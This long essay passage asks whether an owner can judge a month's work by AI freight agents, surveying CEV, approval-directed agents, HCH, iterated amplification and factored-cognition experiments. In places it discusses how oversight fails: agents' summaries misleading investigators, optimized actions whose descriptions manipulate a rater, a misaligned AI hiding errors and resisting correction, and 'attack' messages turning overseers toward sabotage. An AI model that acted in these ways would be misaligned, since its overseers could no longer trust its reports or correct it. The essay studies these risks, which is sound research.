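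A person also has many possible informed selves over a lifetime, because their outlook changes over the years and each stage has its own informed version. Sobel called this the problem of too many voices. The owner who bought one truck at 25 and the owner who is about to sell the company at 60 might receive identical information and want different things. The same information can also allow more than one response. In one of Shemmer's examples, the informed self undergoes a religious conversion that the information permits but does not require, so another informed self with the same facts might not have converted.

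How much this matters depends on the purpose of the test. Someone who wants to define what is good for a person needs an answer in every case, or at least a reason why some cases have none. But crazy88 points out that a procedure for finding out what people value can tolerate some error. The LessWrong discussion concerns a proposal for guiding a very powerful AI by what people would want if they knew more. One suggestion there is to simulate many versions of a person, extrapolated from different times and along different paths, and let them reach a decision by voting and trading with one another. The versions would have to be chosen carefully, because if most of the paths lead to insanity, most of the voters would be insane.

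Even a definition can have gaps. Baldness is a coherent idea although some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not. If nearly every reasonable way of informing the freight owner left the owner angry about the 60 towns, we could fairly conclude that the owner does not endorse the withdrawal. If half of them led to anger and half to relief, there may be no fact about what the owner would endorse, in which case someone should ask the actual owner to decide.

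That reply is adequate as long as nobody exploits the gap. But in a freight company run by agents, the agents also prepare the report. If some representations lead to approval and others to rejection, whoever chooses the representation can often choose the verdict, without stating anything false or leaving out any fact. This needn't involve bad intent. The summaries that misled the investigators at OpenAI apparently just reflected the outlook of the agents they described. So of the objections in this literature, Velleman's probably matters most in practice for an AI-run organization.

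### Contracts are easier to judge than lives

Sobel's argument is much weaker when an owner has to judge an organization's conduct rather than choose which life to live. A contract is a text, and an owner who reads it twice finds much the same contract both times. It hardly matters what it was like, if it was like anything, to be the agent that drafted it.

Experience still matters for understanding the consequences. A table of delivery times doesn't show what it is like to run the only grocery in a town where the truck used to come daily and now comes on Thursdays. An owner who has never lived in such a place might need to spend some time there, or at least listen to the grocer, but could learn a good deal from a few visits. The test does not require the owner to live out the lives of people in all 60 towns, and subtle differences between those lives are unlikely to change the verdict on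 the withdrawal.

The problem of the judge who remembers too much does return in one form, hindsight. An organization's conduct includes its reasons, so the owner has to judge the agents' decisions by what they knew at the time. Suppose the agents dropped the valley routes in March because they expected fuel prices to rise, but prices fell in May. A fully informed owner knows that prices fell, and could find the forecast foolish even if it was reasonable. In experiments published in 1975, Baruch Fischhoff found that people who had learned how an episode ended rated that ending as having been more likely than people who had not, and were largely unaware that the knowledge had influenced them.

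Forgetting works better here than it did for Sobel's judge. The owner could first judge the decision on the March records alone, write down a verdict with reasons, and only then read about May. The notes would preserve nearly everything the owner needs to compare the two verdicts, whereas no note could preserve what a first kiss was like. Ordinary reviewers can already work this way, without any idealization.

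Rosati's argument also applies in a weaker form. A route planner sees a half-empty truck as waste, while the grocer at the end of the road sees it as the reason the shop can stay open. A person who had fully absorbed both outlooks, and had none of their own, might have no basis for preferring either. But the test concerns this owner, who started with particular concerns, such as keeping a family firm solvent or keeping promises to old customers. The owner needs to understand the planner and the grocer well enough to see what is at stake for each, and can then weigh this in light of those concerns. This is a reason to change the owner's character as little as possible while adding information.

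So the arguments from lives don't show that being fully informed about what a company did is contradictory for a person. The freight owner's difficulty is instead in getting from having all the contracts to understanding what they mean as a whole.

### Why a complete file is not comprehension

The philosopher Paul Humphreys introduced the term "epistemic opacity" in his work on computer simulations. Scientists know a weather model's program and its forecast, for example, but the model takes far more steps between the two than any scientist could follow. In Humphreys's 2009 definition, a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time. These are roughly the elements that bear on whether to trust the result. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible for them to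 know all of these elements.

The definition makes opacity relative to a person and a time, so the agents' month of work is opaque to the freight owner today but might be less so after two years of reading. Whether the work is essentially opaque depends on the owner's nature, and an idealization that enlarges memory or attention changes that nature. It therefore makes no sense to ask whether the work is beyond a fully informed owner until someone specifies how much that person may differ from the actual owner.

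The definition also leaves open what counts as an element. If the elements are the individual contracts, the owner can remove the opacity by reading them all and still miss the withdrawal from the towns, because a file can contain every contract without stating what they do together. If relations between pairs of contracts count too, the owner has far more to learn, but the withdrawal still isn't one of the elements, because it takes hundreds of contracts together to empty a valley.

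Mathematicians ran into a similar problem in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-color theorem, which states that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that no two neighboring regions match. Their proof relied on a computer to check well over a thousand configurations, more than anyone could check by hand. Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that this changed what mathematicians meant by a proof. They had expected a proof to be surveyable, meaning that a competent person could verify it from beginning to end. He imagined Martian mathematicians who admire a genius called Simon so much that they accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. He thought relying on a computer has the same form, although people have much better evidence that computers are reliable.

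Paul Teller replied that surveyability concerns the people who check a proof and doesn't affect whether it is a proof. Later events mostly favor that view. In 2005 Georges Gonthier and Benjamin Werner completed a version of the four-color proof in which a computer verified every logical step, and a proof checker later did the same for Navier–Stokes. People can know that such a theorem is true without holding its proof in mind.

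The freight owner can't rely on a checker in the way mathematicians can. If every step of a proof follows from earlier ones, the conclusion holds, whether or not anyone has seen the whole. Mathematicians who can't survey the proof miss some understanding of why the theorem is true, but the theorem is still proved. With the agents' contracts, each of the 40,000 may be acceptable to the owner even if their combined effect is not. A perfectly reliable checker could correctly approve every contract and establish nothing about the towns, so an owner who can't survey the contracts may reach the wrong verdict.

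### Facts without their consequences

In the standard logic of knowledge, which goes back to Jaakko Hintikka's work in 1962, an owner who knew all the contracts would also know about the towns, because the withdrawal follows from the contracts and a map. The logic represents what a person knows by the set of possible situations that their knowledge leaves open. The person knows a statement *p* if *p* is true in every situation in the set. If *q* follows logically from *p*, then *q* is also true in every situation in the set, so the person knows *q* as well. The same holds for what follows from many statements taken together.

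Let the statements be the 40,000 contracts and a map of the routes, and let *q* be the statement that no truck stops in any of the 60 towns. *q* is true in every possible situation that fits the contracts and the map. So according to the logic, an owner who knows the contracts and the map already knows that the towns have no service. By the same rule, anyone who knows the axioms of arithmetic knows every theorem that follows from them. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience. Real people have to work out what follows from the premises, which takes effort and often doesn't happen.

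The term "fully informed" obscures this difference. An owner who knew every fact in the file could still approve of the month's work without noticing that the valley has lost its trucks. If being fully informed also means knowing everything that follows from those facts, no finite mind could qualify. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine, for every computer program, whether it will ever stop running, and a later theorem by Henry Rice extends this to almost any question about what programs do. The freight agents use software, so a judge who had to know all the consequences of its code would sometimes need answers that no procedure can reliably find.

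That last point should not carry much weight, because it would rule out every standard of judgment, including those that auditors and courts use successfully. The owner needs to know only the consequences that matter to the owner's aims, and we can suppose without contradiction that a person knows those.

These combined effects are hard to specify. Forty thousand contracts can be grouped in 2 to the power of 40,000 ways, a number with over 12,000 digits, and each group has its own combined effect. Almost none of these effects would interest anyone. To add the important ones to the file, someone would first have to recognize them, which requires knowing both what the contracts do together and what the owner cares about, so that person would already have done the comprehending. And a note on page 31,000 about the 60 towns would just be one more item for the owner to read, unless something also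 made clear that it mattered more than the pages around it.

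## Would more time or a larger mind let one person comprehend?

If the freight owner has a complete file and still doesn't comprehend the organization, a better reader might. The simplest way to get a better reader is to give the owner more of what readers lack, such as time, memory or suitable concepts. Several proposals for directing powerful AI systems enhance a person in this way, usually in many respects at once. Considering the enhancements one at a time makes it easier to see what each does for the owner and what else about the owner it changes.

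### Time

If the owner never aged and the company stopped changing while the owner read, the owner would eventually finish the 40,000 contracts, and even the 3,400 working years of text that the Navier–Stokes agents produced.

By then the owner would have forgotten most of it. Hermann Ebbinghaus, who tested his own memory for lists of nonsense syllables in the 1880s, found that a day after learning a list he needed about two thirds of the original effort to relearn it. Contracts are easier to remember because they mean something, and people keep what they have learned thoroughly for much longer. In 1984 Harry Bahrick reported on over 700 people who had studied Spanish at school. They forgot a good deal in the first few years, but decades later they still knew much of what they had retained after that period. However, they had met those words many times, whereas the owner reads each contract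 once. By the 30,000th, the owner would probably remember only some general impressions and a few odd cases.

Reading for 3,400 working years, or more than eighty careers, would also change the owner, who would have spent far longer with the agents' records than with customers, drivers or family. The owner could still hold only about four items in mind at a time. More time would let the owner work in stages, but each stage has to produce something the next can use.

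### Notes and perfect recall

When Alan Turing defined computation in 1936, he had in mind a clerk with pencil and paper who looks at a few symbols at a time and follows fixed rules. With enough paper and time, such a clerk can work out anything a computer can. So an owner with an ordinary memory could, in principle, use notes to calculate any computable fact about the contracts, including which towns have lost their trucks.

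But the clerk needs instructions, and anyone who writes "count the trucks for each town" already suspects something about the towns. The clerk may not understand the result either. In 1980 John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese and answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Critics replied that the man and the rulebook together understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rulebook and still not understand Chinese. Philosophers still disagree about what this implies for computers, but the critics mostly accepted that the man himself doesn't understand Chinese. Under the proposed test, the owner is the one who has to understand.

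Most readers would take more ordinary notes. At one line per contract and 40 lines a page, the notes would fill 1,000 pages. That is too much to hold in mind, so the owner condenses each page into one line and ends up with 25 pages. Suppose 600 of the contracts, ten for each town, ended service to the 60 towns in the valley. The first notes would average fewer than one of these contracts per page, and no fair summary of a page would include it. The 25 pages could be accurate throughout and contain nothing about the valley. If the owner had happened to file the contracts by town, the same 600 would have filled 15 pages of notes and been hard to miss.

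An owner with unlimited time can always go back to the originals with a new question. With notes, they therefore don't have to remember everything, but they do have to choose what to reread and why.

With perfect recall, the owner would not need to look anything up twice, but would still have to think of what to ask. The Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria spent decades studying Solomon Shereshevsky, who could repeat long lists years after hearing them once. Luria gave him a table of numbers whose rows began 1 2 3 4, then 2 3 4 5, then 3 4 5 6. Shereshevsky memorized it in his usual laborious way and did not notice the order. He is only one case, and an unusual one, because he remembered things as vivid images that often obscured their meaning. Still, his case shows that a person can remember every item and miss an obvious pattern.

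### Speed, working memory and new concepts

Thinking faster would not help an owner who had unlimited time, though it would help an actual owner with a deadline. Someone who read and thought a thousand times faster could get through the Navier–Stokes agents' output in under four years, but would forget as much of it as a reader at normal speed and could still hold only four items in mind at once. Other people would also seem so slow that a ten-minute call to the grocer in the valley would feel like a week, and the owner might well stop calling.

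A larger working memory would help with the connections between records. An owner who could hold 600 contracts in mind at once might see the withdrawal as a single event. Nobody has ever had such a memory, so we can only guess what it would do to a person. But people can get some of the benefit in other ways. In 1980 Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon described a student who practiced repeating random digits for about 230 hours and went from seven digits to 79. He was a keen runner and heard the digits as running times, so that 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the record for the mile. When the researchers gave him letters instead, he could repeat about six. He had learned to pack more digits into each item, without enlarging his working memory. A map can similarly help a person take in many records at once, but only if someone has thought to plot the towns.

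New concepts would let the owner follow the agents' reasons, which more time and memory would not do by themselves. The owner could learn the agents' route score much as the student learned to use running times, by working with it until they understood a score of 31 immediately. That might take a few months. Learning the score could also change the owner's outlook more than any improvement discussed so far. After a year of thinking in scores, the owner may see the valley as a dozen bad routes and no longer wonder about the grocer.

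### Coherent extrapolated volition

The LessWrong discussion of Sobel's article concerned Yudkowsky's proposal in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which combines nearly all of these enlargements. He proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together.

In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition. To find Fred's volition, the AI would use its information about his mind to predict what he would choose if he also had its information about the boxes. In the full scheme, as LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* summarizes it, the AI would make such predictions for humanity as a whole and look for the desires that converge.

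Yudkowsky's main reason for this indirect route was that the programmers might be wrong about morality. He expected later generations to look back on something normal today the way people now look back on slavery, and he didn't want an AI to make one generation's mistakes permanent. An AI that looks for what people would want after learning more could correct its makers' moral mistakes.

Yudkowsky illustrates "thought faster" with someone who plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, and who would find a simpler way if they had another week to think. But he stipulates that the phrase also covers thinking smarter, including with more neurons, which makes the resulting volition harder to explain to the person as they are now. He calls this difficulty distance. At a short distance, Fred would readily agree once someone explained the volition. At a medium distance, he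 would first need long education and argument. At a long distance, the volition would be "blankly incomprehensible" to him.

In a harder case, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and someone wants to know how he would write the code for a safe one. A crash course would take years, and different possible Freds would probably end up with different designs. But Fred already has relevant wishes. He doesn't know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he would not want anyone to build a machine that filled the solar system with paperclips. Similarly, the freight owner may need months to learn the route score, but the owner's feelings about leaving a valley without deliveries don't depend on knowing the score.

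Yudkowsky dealt with distance by giving more weight to a distant "no" than to a distant "yes". Suppose there were an 80% chance that our remote future selves would place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't grasp. He thought this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Later in the same essay he made this rule an optional extra rather than part of the core design. It still seems sensible, and it is awkward for the proposed test of AI organizations, which looks for a "yes". A greatly enlarged owner's objection to the withdrawal would be a strong reason to stop and look, but their approval, for reasons the actual owner cannot follow, would be much weaker evidence that the agents acted within their direction.

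A common objection is that the AI has to know which changes would make a person wiser. One adviser would send Fred to a rationalist website and another would send him to church, each expecting him to come out wiser. Yudkowsky replies that Fred's own wishes about how to grow should determine how the AI extrapolates him. But the AI must first find out those wishes by some method, and Yudkowsky accepted that the programmers' choice of method could affect the outcome for everyone.

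*SIAI CV critique* takes up another doubt, that the AI might fail to compute any reliable collective volition. In that case, Yudkowsky wanted the system to stop visibly and either call a programmer or shut down. He also considered a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no, but he was unsure whether the scheme needed one. Such a judge would face the freight owner's original problem on a much larger scale, because an ordinary person would be asked to approve something that far better informed minds had produced.

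### Indirect normativity

Yudkowsky left open how the extrapolation would work. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to define it exactly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had introduced the term "indirect normativity" for specifying what is good by describing a way to find out. *Indirect decision theory* gives the general form. It defines the value *U(w)* of a possible state of the world *w* as how good a person would judge *w* to be after an idealized process of reflection. On this proposal, a powerful AI should take the action with the highest expected *U(w)*.

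Christiano specified the reflection mathematically. The definition starts with a detailed record of a person's behavior, including what they perceive and how they respond, and treats the person as the simplest program that fits the record. It then places that simulated person in a virtual room with an extremely powerful computer and as much time as they want. Whatever they finally output serves as the AI's goal. Running the simulation would take far too much computation, so the AI instead reasons about what the output would be, roughly as mathematicians prove things about numbers too large to write down.

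One attraction is that critics can point to a particular step and explain why it would fail. Another is that the people who build an AI, who may be in a hurry, can leave the hard philosophy to someone with unlimited time. Christiano claimed only that the result was, to his knowledge, the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences. He did not consider it an adequate solution.

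The LessWrong post *extrapolating values without outsourcing* objects that the proposal formalizes how to delegate the problem to simulated humans but leaves out how they would solve it. The post instead favors identifying the human decision procedure through neuroscience, idealizing that procedure by its own standards and giving the result to an AI. Defenders reply that the delegation is deliberate. They argue that the simulated people can foresee many of the same dangers as outsiders and guard against them, for example by trying a change to their thinking on one group while another group watches. Critics answer that the simulated people might notice a danger only after they had altered themselves, and that by then they might not mind.

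The objection about outsourcing seems right where comprehension is concerned. The definition picks out whatever the simulated owner would eventually output and gives the owner the means to produce it, but it doesn't describe the owner coming to understand anything. An intelligent owner with such a computer would probably start by building a better reader than themselves. The verdict on the 40,000 contracts might then rest on that reader's understanding, and the owner would be trusting a report, as before. The scheme also needs someone who can use these resources well. Running a freight company for thirty years prepares a person to judge freight contracts, but it doesn't teach them how to improve a mind safely.

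### Approval-directed agents

Two years later Christiano made a less exotic proposal in *Approval-directed agents* (2014), which involves a person called Hugh and an AI called Arthur. Before each action, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate every available action if he considered it at length, and takes the one with the highest expected rating. In this hypothetical, Hugh can have help such as powerful computers, many assistants, the benefit of hindsight and very long periods to think.

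The essay argues for rating an AI's actions instead of giving it a goal because mistakes should then do less harm. If Hugh is apathetic and rates carelessly, Arthur does lackluster work, whereas an AI with a slightly wrong goal has a motive to hide the error and resist correction. Hugh also doesn't have to judge the whole future of the world. People could start with a simple AI and an ordinary overseer and gradually enlarge both, with the overseer approving each step.

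In the essay, Christiano warned that someone who thought for a very long time might come to care less about the real world, or become convinced that they were living in a simulation. He therefore preferred a modest hypothetical, such as what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk under normal conditions, because he thought a person's values and beliefs were unlikely to drift far in that time.

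The drawback is that Arthur can do only what looks good to Hugh. In chess, he would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, even though a stronger player might see better ones. An owner who wants to stay in charge may accept that loss. But a search for the action that Hugh would rate most highly may also find one whose description misleads or manipulates him. The usual reply is that Hugh has to be more capable than whatever generates the options, which is one reason to enlarge his mind along with Arthur's. The essay also suggests that Arthur should choose his own steps of reasoning by Hugh's approval, so that he never sets out to look for errors in Hugh's ratings. Both replies assume that Arthur has no relevant information that Hugh lacks, but the freight agents have a month's worth of such information.

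The freight case exposes a further weakness. Suppose the agents ask, for each of the 40,000 changes, whether the owner would approve it after three hours' thought. That adds up to 60 working years of thinking, which is feasible because it is hypothetical and nobody has to do it. The owner would approve each change, and the valley would still lose its trucks. The essay argues that if Hugh is coherent, a series of steps that he rates highly will add up to behavior that he approves of. But even a coherent freight owner could approve these changes, because the owner rated each contract without thinking about the other 599 in the valley. If each rating must take the others into account, the owner needs to comprehend the whole plan, and three hours won't be enough.

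*Approval-directed agents* acknowledges that an AI made of many approval-directed parts may make decisions too subtle for Hugh to understand, and counts this as an advantage. That helps someone who wants good decisions, but not an owner who has to judge what the parts did together.

### How much would the freight owner need?

The owner could understand this particular withdrawal with some extra time and no larger memory. Reading a table of the number of deliveries in each of the 900 small towns, before and after, would take two and a half hours at ten seconds a row. After a week with the contracts behind the 60 zeros and a few months learning the route score, the owner could follow most of the agents' reasons. Hardly anybody would doubt that the verdict was the owner's own.

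But that estimate assumes somebody knew to make a table of towns. Under the proposed test, the owner has to judge the whole month's conduct, and so must be reasonably sure that nothing else of the kind is hidden in it. Suppose the owner cares about 200 things, such as the drivers' hours, the company's debts and the promises made to old customers, and a table of the same length covers each one. Reading all 200 tables would take 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work, which an owner on leave could do.

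Some effects show up only when two concerns are examined together. The drivers' hours may look fine overall, and so may the mountain routes, while the drivers on the mountain routes are exhausted. There are 19,900 pairs of concerns, and reading a table for each pair would take an owner about 25 working years, which is most of a career. Reading one for every combination of three would take over 1,600 working years, so the owner would need something like the ageless reader's time, with its effects on memory and character. Most combinations are obviously irrelevant, so a sensible owner would skip nearly all of them, but would occasionally miss one that mattered.

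So the minimum enlargement depends less on the number of contracts than on how many of the owner's concerns must be considered together to reveal a problem. If most of the important effects appear under a single heading, three months and good tables are enough, provided the owner can trust whoever made the tables. The owner's list of concerns will also have gaps. Many people realize how much they care about a village shop only when it closes, and an owner who had never thought about the valley would not have asked for a table of towns.

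## Can many small human judgments add up to comprehension?

An idealization could give the freight owner a great many helpers with ordinary minds rather than a larger mind. In this approach, called decomposition, each helper would read a small part of the record and answer a small question about it, and others would combine the answers. If all the helpers are copies of the owner, nobody's memory or character has to change, so the idealized owner might comprehend the agents' work without becoming someone else.

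### Humans consulting HCH

Christiano gave the idea its purest form in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018, first posted in 2016). He imagines that Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, without end. HCH is a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH".

Suppose the freight owner asks whether the agents' month of work was acceptable. The owner might split this into whether the work was legal, whether it made money and whether the agents kept the company's promises. The copy who gets the question about promises splits it by customer, and the copies below split each customer's question by contract. A copy at the bottom reads one contract and answers. Each copy passes its answer back up, and the copy above uses the answers it receives to answer its own question.

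Christiano considered HCH the best precise definition he knew of a person's "enlightened judgment", though he thought it had plenty of problems. A commenter called cousin_it pointed out one of them: the definition requires only that each copy's answers fit those of the copies it consults, and many different sets of answers might do that. For example, if every copy passes the question on and repeats the reply, the definition is satisfied whether they all answer "yes" or all answer "no". Limiting the number of levels solves this problem, because the copies at the bottom then have to answer without consulting others.

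### A tree for 97.5 billion words

Such a tree for the Navier–Stokes agents' 97.5 billion words would be very wide but not very tall. Suppose each reader takes 3,000 words and writes a 300-word report, and each manager reads ten reports and writes another of the same length. That would take 32.5 million readers and eight levels of managers, with 3.25 million managers at the lowest level and one at the top.

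Each person reads at most 3,000 words, which takes about 13 minutes at Brysbaert's average reading speed. If writing a report takes another 15 minutes, the answer reaches the top in under five hours, after some 36 million people have each worked for about half an hour.

The person at the top has room to read 3,000 words but gets only four reports, totaling 1,200 words. Three of those reports cover 30 billion words each, so each contains one word for every 100 million in the record. To reach the top, an important fact must be included in eight successive reports. If each writer has a 90% chance of including it, it reaches the top only 43% of the time. Giving the same pages to several readers would help if their mistakes were random, but copies of one person will tend to overlook the same things.

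### How the tree loses the valley

The freight company's contracts need a much smaller tree. A contract that takes five minutes to read has about 1,200 words, so 16,000 readers can cover all 40,000 contracts by reading two or three each, with five levels of managers above them. As before, 600 of the contracts end service to the 60 towns in the valley.

If the contracts are in no particular order, about 600 readers each find one that ends service to a valley town. Each reader has 300 words for two or three contracts, so they probably mention it and name the town. The managers just above them cover 25 contracts each, which still leaves a dozen words per contract. But a second-level manager covers 250 contracts, about four of which concern the valley. If the manager's report gives every contract equal space, those four get four or five words in total, such as "a few rural stops ended", and the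 towns are no longer named. Higher managers read that phrase in report after report and pass on something similar, so the owner learns that the company has ended some rural stops.

Nobody in this tree has made a mistake. The withdrawal takes up 1.5% of the contracts at every level, and no one has a reason to give it more space until they know the stops are all in one valley.

The owner can recover it by sending questions down the tree instead of waiting for summaries to come up. "Has any town lost all its trucks?" splits into 900 questions, one for each town. For each town, copies search the contracts and report only whether a truck still stops there, so each answer is a single word and nothing gets lost in combining them. The owner learns that 60 towns have no service, then asks where those towns are and who else delivers there, and so finds out about the river and the missing carriers.

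The tree can also cover questions that no one person would have time for. An owner with 200 concerns would need over 1,600 working years to read a table for every combination of three, but 1.3 million copies could read one table each in an afternoon. If one copy in a hundred raised a false alarm, other copies could check those 13,000 alarms. Another way to search such a tree is a debate between two AI systems, which can lead a judge down one branch without visiting the rest.

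Someone still has to think of the useful questions. The owner can ask the copies to suggest some, and one may well propose checking whether any group of customers has lost out together. But the copies all start with the owner's knowledge and blind spots. If the owner has never thought about how much a remote shop depends on a truck, none of the copies has either, at least until one reads a letter from the grocer.

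### Training a model to imitate the tree

Since no one can hire millions of copies of the owner, *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed training an AI model to do what the tree would do, a method called iterated amplification. A person, H, gets a question and can put subquestions to several copies of a model, X. H chooses each new subquestion after reading X's answer to the previous one, then answers the original question after a fixed number of rounds. Amplify<sup>H</sup>(X) denotes H and the copies working together. X then learns to predict the answers this combined system gives.

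At first X answers at random, so H effectively works alone and X learns to answer only easy questions. H can then use X's answers to work out slightly harder questions, which X then learns to answer too. Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that the resulting model imitates a tree two levels deep, then a deeper one with each repetition. To spare H's time, a separate model learns to choose subquestions and combine answers as H would.

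The paper tested this on five artificial tasks. In one, the model had to work out where an item ends up after many repetitions of the same shuffle of 64 items. If σ is the shuffle and *x* the item's starting position, then

σ<sup>2k</sup>(x) = σ<sup>k</sup>(σ<sup>k</sup>(x)).

To find an item's position after 40 repetitions, H asks where the item is after 20, and then where an item starting from that position would be after another 20. On all five tasks, X learned almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

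However, a short program played H. Christiano and colleagues point out that their results therefore don't show whether people can split up real problems. They argue that people can, because human organizations often do better than individuals, and copies of a model should be easier to coordinate than employees. The copies have no office politics and can wait for each other to finish. Together, they need to do only slightly better than a single copy for training to make progress.

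The finished model answers without consulting anyone, and may reach its answers quite differently from the tree. Christiano and colleagues count this as an advantage, because solving a problem piece by piece can be very inefficient. But an owner who wants to understand an answer may have no chain of subquestions to inspect. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which a person assisted by the model also examines the model from time to time during training. These checks may catch a model that is going wrong, but they don't give the owner an explanation of each verdict.

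### Experiments with people and with books

The research organization Ought set out to test whether people could do the splitting. It called the idea factored cognition and defined it as dividing hard thinking among people "who don't know the big picture" (Ought, 2018). In one early trial, programmers worked on a problem in ten-minute turns and left notes for whoever came next. A participant later recalled making good progress when the notes included a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. On other problems the notes ran to ten pages, and reading them sometimes took the whole turn.

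In a later trial, Ought (2020) used Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a whole review and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, for example, that the film takes a progressive view of gender relations. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations. Another expert who had read the review chose quotations that undermined these steps. Judges who had not read the review then each saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

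The trial produced 2,722 judgments on 49 such arguments. Judges who saw only the claim classified 55% of the claims correctly, which was about chance. They classified 65% correctly when they also had quotations and 69% when they had both subclaims and quotations, though the difference between 65% and 69% could easily be due to chance. With both, the method accepted one of 25 false claims but also rejected 14 of 24 true ones. Ought chose the cut-off points after seeing the data, and other cut-offs gave worse results.

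Several failures resemble the freight case. In one, a false claim that a film's characters were high-school students looked plausible because two quotations from the review referred to them as "kids" and "brats". The rest of the review made clear that they were older, but the evidence was too scattered for any short quotation to contain. In another review, a long paragraph described a woman's miserable week, with a racist patient, a traffic jam and a stranger who spoils the plot of her novel. The paragraph as a whole recommended the film, but hardly any of its sentences did so on their own.

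These reviews are about 5,000 characters long and take a few minutes to read, but Ought hoped that deeper trees would eventually handle whole collections of books. Its experts had also read each review before building the argument, so the trial tested whether small judgments can check an understanding that somebody already has, which is easier than producing that understanding.

OpenAI tried decomposition on much longer texts in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021). It trained versions of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to summarize short sections of a novel, then groups of those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. The training books averaged over 100,000 words. People trained the models by writing summaries and by choosing the better of two, and they judged each summary only against the section or group of summaries it was based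 on. They didn't have to read the book. Reading it would have made each example over 50 times as expensive.

To test the result, Wu and colleagues took the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads and paid two people to read each one, write a summary, and rate the model's summaries from one to seven. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored six, and just over 15% scored five. Human summaries sometimes got those scores too, but were much better on average. The model's summaries often read like lists of events. They also scored lower as summaries of whole books than the summaries from any single step did as summaries of their own input, because errors from every level ended up in the final version.

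The model made some errors because it was given too little text at once. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, and the model reported a marriage proposal. The paper also describes a harder problem. Small signs of growing love or resentment can run through a whole book, but each is too minor for a chapter summary, so the book's summary can miss a main theme, in the same way that the freight owner's managers lost the valley.

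GPT-3 could take in only about 1,500 words at a time, and current models can read a whole novel at once, so these scores are weak evidence of what a tree could do today. In late 2025 Alex Zhang, Tim Kraska and Omar Khattab tested a more flexible approach called recursive language models. The model gets its input as a file, writes code to search and divide it, and sends pieces to copies of itself. On questions that required comparing many pairs of entries, GPT-5 scored almost zero when it read the text directly and 58% when it worked this way. Using the same method, it also answered about 91% of questions correctly when the evidence was somewhere in 1,000 documents totaling several million tokens.

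That is good evidence that decomposition can find things in long inputs, including connections between entries. But the questions were specific and had known answers, such as whether any town has lost all its trucks. The six-day investigation at OpenAI, though not a controlled test, was closer to the owner's position because nobody could tell the analysis agents exactly what to look for. Its reports often failed to highlight what mattered most.

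In all this recent work, AI systems do the reading and splitting. If the freight owner used one of these systems, the system would make nearly all of the small judgments, and the owner would supply only the question and the final verdict.

### Small questions and large ones

Even if every reader were a copy of the owner, the tree might not express the owner's judgment. A 2018 disagreement about this centered on how much each copy should see.

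Christiano wanted the questions to be very small for security. In *Universality and security amplification*, he worried about "attacks", messages that would turn a helpful person against the group, such as a clever argument for sabotage. Adding more copies of the person doesn't help, because an argument that persuades one copy will persuade them all. He proposed splitting every question until the pieces are too simple to contain an attack. He felt fairly safe relying on a person who could be asked only 100 million possible questions, which a dedicated team could test by trying them, but not on one who could be asked 10<sup>30</sup>.

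William Saunders, a researcher at Ought, calculated how little text that limit allows. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, 100 million combinations cover only two words. Ordinary English is more predictable, so the same limit allows about ten words, and a limit of 10<sup>30</sup> allows fewer than 40. By this standard, the freight owner's copies, with 3,000 words each, would be answering very large questions.

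Saunders thought the two kinds of tree had different strengths. People who get between 15 minutes and a day for each question can use common sense and notice when something seems odd, but one misled copy may mislead others. People who see only ten words at a time could in principle be replaced by a table listing their answer to every possible input, so someone has to work out beforehand how to combine such answers into good reasoning. He concluded that this second version is no longer much like an AI learning to reason from humans. He also warned that people might be overconfident if they found the approach plausible while imagining the large questions and then counted Christiano's confidence in the small ones as further support.

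Christiano accepted that the tree would lose some abilities if each copy saw only small questions. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who often debated these proposals with him, had suggested the example of translation. A person who speaks French can translate a sentence on reading it but can't state all the knowledge they use. If no copy sees the whole sentence, the tree loses that knowledge and may have to fall back on a dictionary. Christiano called a person limited in this way an "impoverished overseer", able to answer only the billion most common questions. He thought such overseers might be enough if many of them together could still reason their way to arbitrarily difficult conclusions, but he did not know whether they could.

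Wei Dai argued in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018) that the same loss affects knowledge of what other people want. To help someone well, a person imagines their situation, guesses what they meant and weighs several considerations, mostly without being able to say how. A system that divided this work into small pieces would take requests too literally and often fail to notice that they were ambiguous.

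This also applies to the owner's values. A copy who reads "pickup at the general store changes from daily to weekly" has reached the ten-word limit. The copy can say that service has fallen, but so could anyone who reads English. A childhood in such a town or a promise to the grocer's father might make this owner angry about the change, but it won't affect the copy's answer unless the copy sees more of the situation. If the questions are small enough, copies at the bottom of the tree would give nearly the same answers whether the owner loves the valley or wants to leave it.

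Christiano replied that the system could learn what it lacks by consulting books and human experts. Dai answered that the problem would recur when the system learned from people. If it learns from them in large pieces, an attack may have corrupted what they teach, and if it learns in small pieces, it again misses what they can't put into words.

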